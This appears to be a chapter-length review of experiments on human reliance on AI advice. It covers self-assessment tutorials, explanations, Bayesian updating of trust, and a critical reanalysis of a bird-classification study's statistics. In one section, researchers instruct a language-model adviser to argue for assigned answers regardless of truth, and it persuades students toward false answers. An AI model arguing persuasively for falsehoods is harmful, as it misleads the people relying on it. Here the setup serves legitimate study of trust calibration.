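If poor self-assessment causes poor reliance, correcting it should help. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 249 people and a set of logical reasoning questions. Participants answered six questions, and after each answer they saw an AI's advice and could revise. They then estimated how many of their final answers were right. Next, they answered four more questions, which for half of them served as a tutorial that showed the correct answers and explained why any wrong choices were wrong. Everyone then answered another six questions with advice. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six.

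In the first set, people who overrated themselves had an RAIR and an RSR of 0.27. Those who judged their score correctly had 0.58 and 0.41, and those who underrated themselves did best, with 0.65 and 0.67. The table shows the results for the 87 people who misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial.

| | Overrated themselves (50 people) | Underrated themselves (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
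| Final accuracy | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
| RAIR | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.68 → 0.45 |
| RSR | 0.29 → 0.52 | 0.72 → 0.30 |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 31% → 36% | 47% → 48% |

Both groups estimated their scores more accurately after the tutorial. People who had overrated themselves relied on the AI somewhat more appropriately, although the gains did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance. Those who had underrated themselves relied on it much less appropriately.

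Much of this pattern could have appeared even if the tutorial neither helped one group nor hurt the other. Suppose everyone guesses that they got four of the six questions right. Those who happen to get five right count as underrating themselves, and those who happen to get three right count as overrating themselves. Their luck tends to even out in the next set, so the first group's scores tend to fall and the second group's tend to rise, an effect called regression to the mean. He and colleagues could check for it by splitting the people who didn't take the tutorial in the same way, but they report these changes only for those who did.

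They suggest instead that the tutorial made the second group overconfident, or put them off the AI by showing them its mistakes. Either effect should have made the group switch to the AI's answer less often. But the group switched just as often as before, only on the wrong questions, which fits good luck followed by bad luck better than a new distrust of the AI.

He and colleagues also report that improvements in self-assessment accounted for 59% of the gain in accuracy among people who had overrated themselves. But they calculated self-assessment as the estimated score minus the actual score, so overrating falls automatically whenever a person's score rises and their estimate stays the same. The estimate also covered final answers, given after the AI's advice, so people who handled advice badly were more likely to be counted as overrating themselves.

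The fairest comparison, between everyone randomly given the tutorial and everyone who wasn't, showed no significant difference in accuracy, RAIR or RSR on the last six questions. He et al. think that opposite effects on the two groups cancelled out. That is possible, but the tutorial may also have had little effect on either group. Even a clear success would have been hard to interpret, because the tutorial taught people about the task and showed them the AI's mistakes as well as their own.

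*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) examines self-assessment more directly. Its three studies tested how the soundness of people's self-confidence related to appropriate reliance on an AI, compared three ways to make self-confidence better founded, and added such a method to AI-assisted decisions. The method had both advantages and limitations. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that receiving advice raised people's confidence in themselves as well as in the AI.

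### Spotting an error and correcting it

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling people how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Such descriptions will help only people who can tell which group a case belongs to. If the wildlife volunteer can't recognise a cowbird, she won't know which photographs to distrust when she is told that the classifier often gets cowbirds wrong. She could use a warning about birds in shade, because she can see whether a bird is in shade.

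Even when she knows that a suggestion is doubtful, she needs a better alternative. Suppose the classifier is right only 40% of the time when it labels a shaded bird an ani, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other three species. Each of those then has a 20% chance of being correct. If she can't tell the species apart, she should still answer "ani", even though it is probably wrong. A volunteer who can recognise these birds 70% of the time should ignore the suggestion and use her own judgment.

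An exception occurs when the AI's errors follow a pattern that reveals the right answer. If every shaded bird wrongly labelled an ani is a cowbird, the volunteer can answer "cowbird" and be right 60% of the time without knowing what a cowbird looks like. With only two possible answers, knowing that the AI is wrong always reveals the right one. A good enough mental model can therefore sometimes replace skill at the task, but with several possible answers it usually has to include much more detail than where to trust the AI.

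*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) fits this reasoning. Showing people the AI's confidence in each prediction helped them trust it more when it was more likely to be right. The researchers concluded that whether this improves decisions may depend on whether the person knows something that makes up for the AI's errors. The assembly-line players got that knowledge from the compute button. The StarCraft players already had some, since that study recruited people with 50 to 100 hours of experience in the game.

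### What failed explanations can prove

Many researchers hoped that people would rely on an AI more appropriately if it explained its recommendations, because a poor explanation would help them spot a poor recommendation. By 2021, several experiments had found that explanations made people more accurate. But Bansal and colleagues (2021) noticed that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, who would have done even better if they had copied its answers.

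They therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law-school admission questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the admission questions. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument. The explanation covered either the recommended answer alone or the two most likely answers.

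On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, people who saw the AI's confidence scored 89%, and people who also saw the words supporting its recommendation highlighted scored 88%. On average, teams were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks (beer reviews, book reviews and admission questions), but explanations added no significant improvement on any of them. For beer reviews and admission questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes by about 5%, perhaps because most of those mistakes were obvious and people learned to be wary.

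Newer studies haven't found explanations much more helpful. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, a fuller display that included explanations mostly made people follow more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment with about 200 participants, some of whom saw explanations of an AI's verdict or of its uncertainty. Neither kind changed how confident people were in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI. Both measures were self-reported, however, and people may not know how much they rely on advice.

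Bansal and colleagues' results count against the explanations as an aid to decisions, but leave open whether a better mental model of the AI would have improved reliance. They asked participants how useful the AI was and how they had used it, but did not test whether participants could predict its mistakes. The explanations may not have improved people's mental models at all. Highlighted words show which parts of a review influenced the AI, but a reader could study them closely without learning what kinds of review it gets wrong.

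A researcher could test people's mental models of the AI by showing them new cases and asking them to predict whether it will be right. If explanations improved these predictions but not reliance, that would be evidence that a better mental model isn't enough to improve reliance. If they improved neither, the explanations failed to teach people about the AI. Druce and colleagues did measure mental models, and found that they improved along with performance.

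*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance* (2024) measured a narrower belief, whether people knew that an AI's stated confidence was too high or too low. With help, 76% of participants recognised an underconfident AI, significantly more than without it. Help also lowered people's trust when the AI was overconfident. But people who know that an AI is overconfident may still not know how much to discount what it says. According to *Learning to Trust* (2026), they can learn this with practice.

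An explanation could also give a person a more accurate view of the AI but an inflated view of their own knowledge. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that people who read a fluent explanation may mistake its clarity for their own understanding. If so, the volunteer might learn more about the classifier's weaknesses without relying on it more appropriately, because she now overrates her own knowledge of birds. To detect this, an experiment would have to measure people's beliefs about both the AI and their own knowledge.

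### Uneven errors in generative AI

Generative AI can fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard, a pattern researchers call the "jagged frontier". If people expect tasks to be as easy or hard for an AI as they are for themselves, its failures on these easy tasks should be especially hard to anticipate.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI tool's errors affect people's reliance on it. Their 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

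People bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids did not differ significantly between people who saw errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw errors on hard ones (25 cents). Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy tasks to discourage people more than errors on hard ones. They now suggest separating whether an AI's pattern of errors matches what people expect from how clearly people can see the pattern. For example, people readily rely on a calculator, though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do.

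Average bids can't show whether participants had learned the pattern. Someone who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams should bid little for easy ones and a lot for hard ones, while someone who had seen it fail on hard diagrams should do the reverse. Both could understand the tool perfectly and still have the same average bid. The result therefore shows that people didn't avoid a tool because it made strange errors, but it doesn't show that they could work around those errors.

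Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recruited 23 experienced quiz players to compete in teams, with AI agents whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI agents and then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 43% of the time and a randomly chosen agent was right 59% of the time, but the final answers were right 82% of the time. The organisers had written the questions so that people and AI would struggle with different ones, which left unusually large scope for complementary performance.

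The players were much worse at using advice when one of the agents made the same mistake they did. In those cases, they failed to adopt an available correct answer 64.5% of the time. Knowing each agent's general record would have helped only partly, because the players also needed to doubt an answer they had reached themselves and an agent had just agreed with.

Skill at the quiz didn't predict skill at using the AI. One strong team ignored too much good advice, and one weak team accepted too much bad advice. Nine teams are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but the result counts against assuming that people who know more about a task will automatically handle advice better. Over successive rounds, the teams became better at choosing the right agent when the two disagreed.

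## Learning how reliable the AI is

Researchers usually use Bayes' rule as the standard for how much people such as the quiz players should learn from an AI's successes and failures. The rule is a formula from probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence.

### How far one error should move a belief

Suppose the wildlife volunteer starts out believing that the classifier is right with probability $p$. How far an error should lower her estimate depends on how firmly she holds it. The Beta-Bernoulli model expresses this firmness as a number $S$ of imaginary earlier cases. If $p$ is 0.7 and $S$ is 10, she reasons as though she had already watched the classifier label ten photographs and get seven right. She then adds real results to the imaginary ones:

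$$\text{new estimate} = \frac{S\,p + \text{successes}}{S + \text{successes} + \text{failures}}$$

One failure lowers her estimate to 7/11, or about 0.64. One success would have raised it to 8/11, or about 0.73. The failure changes her estimate more because she expected a success. If she had started with the same estimate but an $S$ of 100, one failure would have lowered it only to 0.69.

Even someone who follows this rule perfectly can be wrong for a long time. If the classifier gets only three of the next ten photographs right, her estimate falls from 0.7 to 10/20, or 0.5, still well above 0.3. A mistaken belief after ten cases is therefore not necessarily a sign of poor learning.

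The model assumes that every case is equally informative about the next, so it describes how people learn the AI's overall accuracy but not how they learn which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong.

### One assistant, three tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared 240 people with this rule. Participants used one simulated assistant for three tasks, in random order. They spotted grammatical errors, planned a day's travel and answered questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. On each of ten trials per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

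To calculate each person's Bayesian step, the researchers needed to know $S$. Before each task, they asked participants what they would believe after one success and after one failure. Under the model, the gap between these two beliefs is $1/(S+1)$. Someone who would say 73% after a success and 64% after a failure has a gap of about 1/11, so her $S$ is about 10. Some people gave answers that don't fit the model, and in many of those cases the researchers assumed a value for $S$.

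On average, participants revised their ratings in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. The slope relating their revisions to the Bayesian ones was between 0.47 and 0.52, depending on how the researchers handled unusable answers; a slope of 1 would have matched the rule.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People who rated the AI ten points higher at the end of one task rated it about three points higher at the start of the next. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted these starting ratings when the researchers left people's earlier ratings out of the analysis. The order of the tasks was random, so the carryover wasn't only due to some people rating everything highly.

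Biswas and colleagues treat the carry-over as irrational because, in their view, a rational person would start afresh on an unrelated task. That standard seems too strict. Participants used the same assistant throughout, and someone who has seen it fail at grammar has some reason to expect worse travel plans from it. Carrying beliefs over is a mistake only to the extent that people overestimate how strongly an AI's abilities are correlated, as Kelly and colleagues' trivia players may have done.

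Participants acted partly on these beliefs. In an analysis that included both measures, people who rated the AI ten points higher had about 21% higher odds of letting it answer, while those ten points more confident in themselves had about 14% lower odds. This fits the view that people compare the AI with themselves, although the experiment didn't vary either belief on its own.

### Still reports and still beliefs

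An average slope of one half could mean that people always move half as far as they should, or that they often don't move at all and move about as far as they should when they do. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the 7,200 trials to separate these possibilities. Participants kept exactly the same rating after 67.3% of trials, and changed it by less than five points or not at all after 76.4%.

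| Ratings included | Slope |
|---|---|
| All those with a usable benchmark | 0.494 |
| Excluding sequences that a "no change" model described best | 0.682 |
| Only sequences with at least two changes | 0.719 |
| Only ratings that changed | 0.949 |

The last figure includes only ratings that changed, so it leaves out every trial on which someone responded too weakly to move the slider. Change is part of what the slope is supposed to measure, so although the figure looks almost perfectly Bayesian, it doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly once they start to learn.

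This can be misleading. Suppose the volunteer starts at 70%, with an $S$ of 10, and sees four failures in a row. Her belief always moves half as far as the rule prescribes, and she reports it to the nearest ten.

| After failure | Bayesian estimate | Her belief | Her report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6% | 66.8% | 70% |
| 2 | 58.3% | 64.2% | 60% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 61.9% | 60% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 60% |

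Her report changes only once, dropping ten points after the second failure. The Bayesian estimate drops 5.3 points on that trial. She underreacts every time, but that single change in her report makes her appear to overreact to bad news.

For the same reason, a person's belief can change while her report stays the same. After the first failure, her belief falls by three points, but she still reports 70%. People may round their answers or wait until a change seems worth reporting, and some may tire of answering after every trial.

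Some participants never changed a rating within any of the three tasks. Their ratings were off by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a task, so they hadn't simply been right from the start. The other participants reduced their average error from 30.5 points to 21.1, although the AI's results were no more surprising to them than to the first group. Rounding alone can't easily explain why someone would keep the same rating through ten trials with an AI that is wrong on seven of them. These participants may not have cared about the slider, or they may have failed to learn how reliable the AI was.

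People's choices could help to distinguish these explanations. If the volunteer keeps reporting 70% but stops using the classifier's suggestions, she has probably learned something that her ratings don't show. Biswas and colleagues did not model ratings and choices together, but they suggest doing so as a next step.

### Learning what the AI's confidence means

*Learning to Trust* measured learning through decisions instead of ratings. In each of 50 trials, 200 participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots and its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. Unknown to them, the colours had equal numbers of dots, so skill at the task didn't help. Always trusting the AI didn't help either, because it was right half the time. To do well, participants had to learn what its confidence scores meant.

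Most participants learned how reliable the AI was. Between the first ten trials and the last ten, their accuracy rose from 62% to 86% when the AI's confidence was neither too high nor too low overall, from 55% to 87% when the AI was overconfident, and from 62% to 88% when it was underconfident. In a fourth version, where the AI was more often right when it reported low confidence, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

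The researchers explain these results with a model in which a person translates the AI's stated confidence $c$ into her own belief $v$ that it is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is her baseline trust and $w$ is how much the stated confidence sways her. After each trial she adjusts both in proportion to her prediction error, which is $1 - v$ if the AI was right and $-v$ if it was wrong. The Beta-Bernoulli rule also updates in proportion to the error, but its learning rate shrinks as evidence accumulates, while the rates in this model stay fixed.

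According to the fitted model, participants initially thought the AI had about a 65% chance of being right when it reported 50% confidence, and they expected higher confidence to mean higher accuracy. Those who mastered the reversed scores ended with an average $w$ of −2.15, so they had learned to expect lower accuracy when confidence was higher. Those who failed ended with a $w$ of almost exactly zero, so they had stopped expecting high confidence to mean high accuracy but had not learned that the relationship was reversed.

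These conditions were unusually good for learning because participants had one visible clue and immediate feedback, and someone who read the clue perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. Participants also learned which particular verdicts to believe, which is more useful than knowing an overall accuracy rate.

### Assistants with good and bad records

A conversational AI assistant also argues for its answers, which may distract people from its track record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a large language model that the researchers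 had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true.

The first four conversations established the adviser's record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer all four times, a mixed one twice and an unhelpful one never. In the fifth and last conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how many participants then switched to the adviser's answer.

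| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI (123 students) | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI (128 students) | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI in conversation | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI in conversation | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | no | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
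| 4: another person | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Experiment 3 provides the best evidence that feedback matters, because it randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. With feedback, people who conversed with an assistant followed the helpful one much more often than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, they followed the unhelpful one slightly more often, but the difference could be due to chance. One-line hints, which gave an answer without reasons, showed a similar pattern, though people followed them less often. People can therefore learn that a source is unreliable without a conversation, but conversation makes any source more persuasive.

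The students without feedback resisted some false claims. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 83% of the time if it was helpful and 53% if it was unhelpful. Yet those who had just rejected its bad arguments were as likely as the others to accept its answer on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

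The design also removed a clue that people often have outside the laboratory. When someone's firm beliefs in a field are mostly right, an assistant that often contradicts them is probably unreliable. For the first four conversations, the researchers chose two questions that the participant had confidently answered correctly and two that she had confidently answered wrongly. Helpful and unhelpful assistants therefore each agreed with her twice and disagreed twice, so she could not tell them apart by counting disagreements. The experiments show that people may fail to detect a bad adviser without feedback, but not that they always will.

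### Trust that starts high

People relied heavily on the AI before it had a track record. In Experiment 4, with 386 adults recruited online, 83% of those who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation came to agree with it. By the last conversation, this share had risen to 90% when the AI had a helpful record, which wasn't a statistically significant increase, and fallen to 55% when its record was mixed. Experiment 1 showed a similar decline over the first four conversations. Counting only conversations in which the assistant disagreed with the participant, agreement with the mixed assistant fell from 77% to 54%, and agreement with the unhelpful one fell from 56% to 35%.

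Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in these assistants starts high, and that people lose trust rather than gain it. Their evidence that people lose trust is stronger than their evidence that people don't gain it. In Experiment 4, the AI argued for the truth in most of the first conversations compared but only about half of the last ones, which made a gain harder to see. When the researchers compared only conversations where the AI was equally likely to argue for either side, a record of being helpful raised agreement with the AI from 74% to 90%.

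It is less clear that people lost too little trust. In Experiment 1, 61% still followed an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four, which could be rational if they had trusted it firmly to begin with. For example, someone might begin with an estimate of 0.8 and an $S$ of 20, perhaps because she has used similar assistants before. After four failures, the Bayesian rule lowers her estimate only to 16/24, or 0.67. If she thinks her own answer has a 60% chance of being right, she should still defer. The experiment didn't measure how firmly the students had trusted the assistant at the start, so we can't tell whether the 61% were irrational.

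In Experiment 4, other participants played the adviser and argued for assigned answers, which they often didn't understand. Some defended a true answer with invented facts. People followed these human advisers only slightly more after four right answers than after two, a difference that could be chance. The feedback was equally clear for human and AI advisers, so people must have been judging the explanations as well as the track record.

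### When better trust cannot improve accuracy

The last question in Experiment 1 could not show whether better-calibrated trust leads to better answers. It had only two possible answers, and the assistant was right for about half the participants, regardless of its record. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often can expect to be right half the time, however much of it they follow. Learning from the assistant's record could therefore change how often people followed its advice without making their answers more accurate. To gain accuracy, they would have had to tell its sound arguments from its unsound ones.

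The students could not reliably tell the assistant's false answers from its true ones. On the last question, they accepted 82% of its false answers and 76% of its true ones, a difference that wasn't significant. Their accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after, while their average confidence in their answer rose from 21% to 76%.

In Experiment 3, learning from the assistant's record did affect accuracy, raising it when the assistant had been unhelpful and lowering it when the assistant had been helpful. The last question was always one that the student had confidently answered correctly, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who followed it went from right to wrong. With feedback, 79% of students kept the right answer if the assistant had been unhelpful, but only 33% did if it had been helpful. Without feedback, the figures were 52% and 62%.

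Feedback was therefore associated with better answers for one group and worse answers for the other. The students who trusted the helpful assistant had reasonably learned to do so from its four right answers, but the researchers then had it give misleading advice. Whether people benefit from learning an AI's record depends on whether that record predicts what the AI will do next, and in these two experiments it did not.

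### A hundred and sixty rounds without feedback

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) gave people much more practice but no feedback in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is the mechanism that produces the information a person receives.) In each of 160 rounds, 377 participants saw a photograph of a face and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw an AI's prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate.

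If an estimate above 50% counts as an answer of "over 21", participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, so they would have gained another ten percentage points by always copying it. In this task, unlike in the last question of Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants could have done better just by learning that the AI was more accurate than they were.

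Accuracy showed no significant trend over the rounds, and there was no sign that people changed how they used the advice. This isn't surprising, because participants never found out anyone's true age. They could only compare the AI's advice with their own judgments, and the two agreed 62.5% of the time. The average could also hide some people learning to trust the AI more while others learned to trust it less.

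After seeing the recommendation, participants left 78.6% of their estimates unchanged. This is similar to the 67.3% from the reanalysis of Biswas and colleagues' data, but it concerns beliefs about a face, not about the AI's reliability. Participants had little reason to change many of these estimates. For example, someone already 95% sure that a person is over 21 learns little when the AI agrees.

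Other estimates moved less than one would expect. The AI's recommendation was "over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and about 30% of those who were under. If its errors were unrelated to what the participant saw, Bayes' rule would raise an estimate of 45% to about 69% after that recommendation. Participants in that range moved by an average of only 8 points. Extreme estimates moved more than this simple calculation implies. Participants who had put the probability at 10% or less went from an average of 2.5% to 31.8%, while Bayes' rule would take them to only about 7%. Their first answers were right only 62% of the time, so such extreme estimates were probably overconfident, and it was sensible to moderate them.

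### From a better belief to better reliance

In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues distinguish three failures that an average slope can hide. Feedback may not change a person's reported belief, may change it too little, or may change it without changing how much she relies on the AI. A running tally of the AI's results might help someone whose belief isn't changing, but it would do little for someone who already knows the AI's record and doesn't act on it.

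Both of the other studies show signs of this last failure. At the end of Experiment 1, students rated the unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and the helpful one 4.1. They knew the unhelpful assistant had often been wrong, but most had still just taken its advice. In Experiment 2, students without feedback said the helpful assistant had made fewer errors than the unhelpful one, yet they followed both equally often. Students gave these ratings after the last conversation, so the ratings don't show exactly what they believed when they made their choice.

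Kovach and colleagues told half their participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, that this was better than most people, and how often it was right for each age group. At the end, these participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy were off by an average of 13.8 points, compared with 18.4 for the others. But they used the recommendations in much the same way as the others, and their final answers were no more accurate. Across both groups, people who thought the AI was more accurate gave its advice more weight, and people who were more confident in their own first estimates gave it less. Knowing the AI's accuracy may not have helped much because participants still didn't know how accurate they were themselves.

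However, people who change their beliefs about an AI's accuracy don't always need to change how much they rely on it. Suppose the volunteer lowers her estimate of the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 70%. Her choices should change only on photographs where her own chance of being right is between 70% and 90%. An experiment with few such photographs could find no change in reliance because participants had almost no reason to change it.

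## Learning the task from the AI: the 2023 bird classification experiment

Several experiments on how people learn an AI's reliability gave participants little chance to improve at the task itself. In their bird experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked whether people who get better at identifying birds while working with an AI also get better at deciding when to follow it.

### The hypotheses

Schemmer and colleagues made five predictions. They expected labelled examples beside the AI's advice to help people learn the task, and this learning to raise both RSR and RAIR. They also expected the examples to raise each ratio independently of learning.

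They expected the direct routes to work through a better mental model of the AI. For instance, a participant might notice that the examples look nothing like the bird in front of her and suspect that the AI is wrong, even if she couldn't name the bird.

### What the participants did

The four species were the ones the wildlife volunteer sorts: American crow, groove-billed ani, shiny cowbird and boat-tailed grackle. The researchers took 216 photographs from a public collection, keeping only all-black birds because people in pilot tests had relied on colour, which didn't reliably separate the species. Participants saw numbered labels such as "Class 2" instead of species names.

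One hundred people took part online in April 2023. Each saw one example of every species and then classified eight photographs as a first test. In each of the 16 main trials, participants classified a photograph, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Half the participants saw only the suggestion, while the other half also saw labelled photographs. Everyone then took a second test of eight photographs without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues defined learning as the number of correct answers on the second test minus the number on the first.

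The researchers gave participants no feedback during the trials and didn't tell them how accurate the AI was. The classifier was right on 88% of photographs overall, but the researchers chose the 16 trials so that it was right on eight and wrong on eight. This gave them enough wrong suggestions to calculate RSR. It also made the AI about as accurate as the participants, who got a little over half the photographs right on the first test.

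### Why examples can teach when the advice is wrong

Participants in the examples group saw photographs of the species the AI suggested, along with two photographs of the species it ranked second most likely. For the second species, the researchers chose the photographs that most resembled the bird being classified.

The labels on these photographs came from the original collection, not the AI's predictions, so they were right even when the advice was wrong. If the AI mistakes a grackle for a crow, a volunteer who sees labelled photographs of both birds beside its suggestion can still learn that grackles have longer, keel-shaped tails. A volunteer who sees only the suggestion has nothing to check it against, and if she believes it, she wrongly learns that the bird is a crow.

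Examples can also improve an answer without teaching anything lasting. The volunteer might compare the bird with the photographs, pick the closest match and soon forget the difference. When a classifier's first choice is wrong, its second is often right, so the examples may include the correct species. Such matching could raise RSR without any learning or a better mental model of the AI.

### Learning and reliance in the two groups

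The researchers analysed 94 of the 100 participants.

| | Advice alone (48 people) | Advice and examples (46 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First test, out of 8 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
| Second test, out of 8 | 4.35 | 4.89 |
| Learning | −0.19 | 0.63 |
| RSR | 64.9% | 74.6% |
| RAIR | 57.8% | 66.0% |

People who saw examples improved by an average of 0.63 photographs. Those who saw only advice got slightly worse, though that decline could easily be due to chance. The difference in learning between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, this is evidence that the examples taught people something about the birds, even though the AI was wrong half the time.

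The effect was small, however, and the evidence for it is fragile. About a third of the 0.82-photograph difference in learning arose because the examples group happened to start with a lower score. The researchers also removed one person from that group as an outlier because their score fell by five between the tests. Judging by the published means and standard deviations, adding that person back would reduce the difference to about 0.70 and raise the p-value to about 0.09. But the researchers also removed four people who got nothing right on the first test, and the group sizes imply that three of them saw examples. These people could not have got worse, so including them might have widened the difference again.

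Schemmer and colleagues say they corrected for multiple comparisons, which makes a chance result less likely to count as significant. But 0.04 is the p-value their test gives without a correction. Correcting for even two comparisons would double it to 0.08.

The experiment also can't show that people learned specifically from the AI. The examples group saw many more labelled birds and spent longer on the study, an average of 12 minutes 36 seconds compared with 9 minutes. They might have learned just as much from labelled photographs without AI advice.

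Neither RSR nor RAIR differed significantly between the groups. The volunteer's scores of 69 and 73 in the earlier worked example were based on rounded versions of these values, so the differences, if real, would reflect better discernment. But the samples were small, and the data are compatible with a true difference of about −2 to 21 percentage points in RSR and about −7 to 23 in RAIR. We therefore can't infer much from the lack of a significant difference about whether examples improve reliance.

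Schemmer and colleagues did not test for CTP. A rough calculation suggests that both groups may have achieved it, but mainly because the AI was wrong so often. Suppose participants' first answers were right 55% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. The formula for team accuracy then gives about 58% with advice alone and 63% with examples, both better than the AI's 50% on these trials. If the AI had its usual accuracy of 88%, the same RSR and RAIR would give the examples group only about 79%, much better than the person alone but much worse than the AI.

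### The path model

Schemmer and colleagues tested the five predictions together with a path model, a set of regression equations estimated at the same time. One equation predicts learning from whether a person saw examples, and the others predict RSR and RAIR from learning and examples. All the equations also control for the person's score on the first test.

| Path | Estimate | Statistically significant? |
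|---|---|---|
| Examples → learning | 0.68 | yes |
| Learning → RSR | 0.05 | yes |
| Learning → RAIR | below 0.01 | no |
| Examples → RSR directly | 0.04 | no |
| Examples → RAIR directly | 0.09 | no |

To find how much examples raised RSR through learning, one multiplies the first two estimates:

$$0.68 \times 0.05 = 0.034$$

The 0.68 is in test photographs, because it equals the 0.82 difference in learning after adjusting for the groups' different starting scores. The paths to RSR and RAIR seem to be in proportions, although the paper describes the model as logistic, which would normally put them in log-odds. The direct path to RAIR is 0.09, close to the raw difference of 8 percentage points, which would be about 0.35 in log-odds. If the paths are in proportions, 0.034 means 3.4 percentage points of RSR.

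That effect is small. A typical participant was probably right at first on about four of the eight photographs that the AI got wrong, so an RSR 3.4 points higher would save about one more right answer per seven people over the whole experiment. This estimate is rough, because the published paths imply a total difference in RSR of about 6 points between the groups, not the 9.7 points observed.

Schemmer and colleagues report no test of the combined effect. That effect is the product of two uncertain estimates, so it is uncertain too, although some researchers accept two significant links as evidence of mediation. The Sobel test, a common approximation, gives a p-value between about 0.01 and 0.12 for the significance levels they report. A confidence interval would have shown whether the effect could be close to zero.

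The model's overall fit, which the researchers describe as excellent, adds little support. Fit measures show how closely a model reproduces the relationships in the data. This model includes every path from examples and the first test to learning, and from all three to RSR and RAIR, so a good fit was almost guaranteed. The paper gives one of the four fit values, the standardised root mean squared residual (SRMR), as 4.06, although the researchers' own criterion is a value below 0.08. This is probably a misprint, since the other three values are almost perfect.

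### Learning or skill?

The link from learning to RSR is the central evidence that learning improves reliance. But the first test enters the model twice, once as part of the learning score and once as a control. The path from the first test to RSR is 0.08, so the relevant part of the equation is:

$$0.05\,(\text{second} - \text{first}) + 0.08\,(\text{first}) = 0.05\,(\text{second}) + 0.03\,(\text{first})$$

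The model therefore shows that people who did well on either test tended to have a higher RSR. This would be true even if nobody had learned anything, because the two tests would then be rough measurements of the same skill, and together they would predict RSR better than either one alone. In the path model, the second test's contribution would look like an effect of learning.

An eight-photograph test is a very rough measurement. If a volunteer always has a 55% chance of naming each bird, the difference between her two scores will vary by luck alone, with a standard deviation of about 2.0. In the experiment, the standard deviation of learning was 1.9 in both groups, so most of the variation between individuals could have been luck. Luck tends to average out across a group, so measuring the effect of examples on learning doesn't have the same problem.

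Regression to the mean also helps to explain why people with higher first scores appeared to learn less. In the path model, each extra photograph right on the first test went with 0.5 less learning. (The paper's text calls this effect positive, but its diagram gives −0.5, which is also the value that fits the group averages.)

RSR is just as imprecise because, with about four relevant photographs per person, one decision changes a participant's RSR by about 25 percentage points. RAIR was undefined for people who had no photographs on which they were first wrong and the AI was right. The researchers assigned them their group's average, which makes people look more alike than they were. Learning can also change which photographs count towards each ratio.

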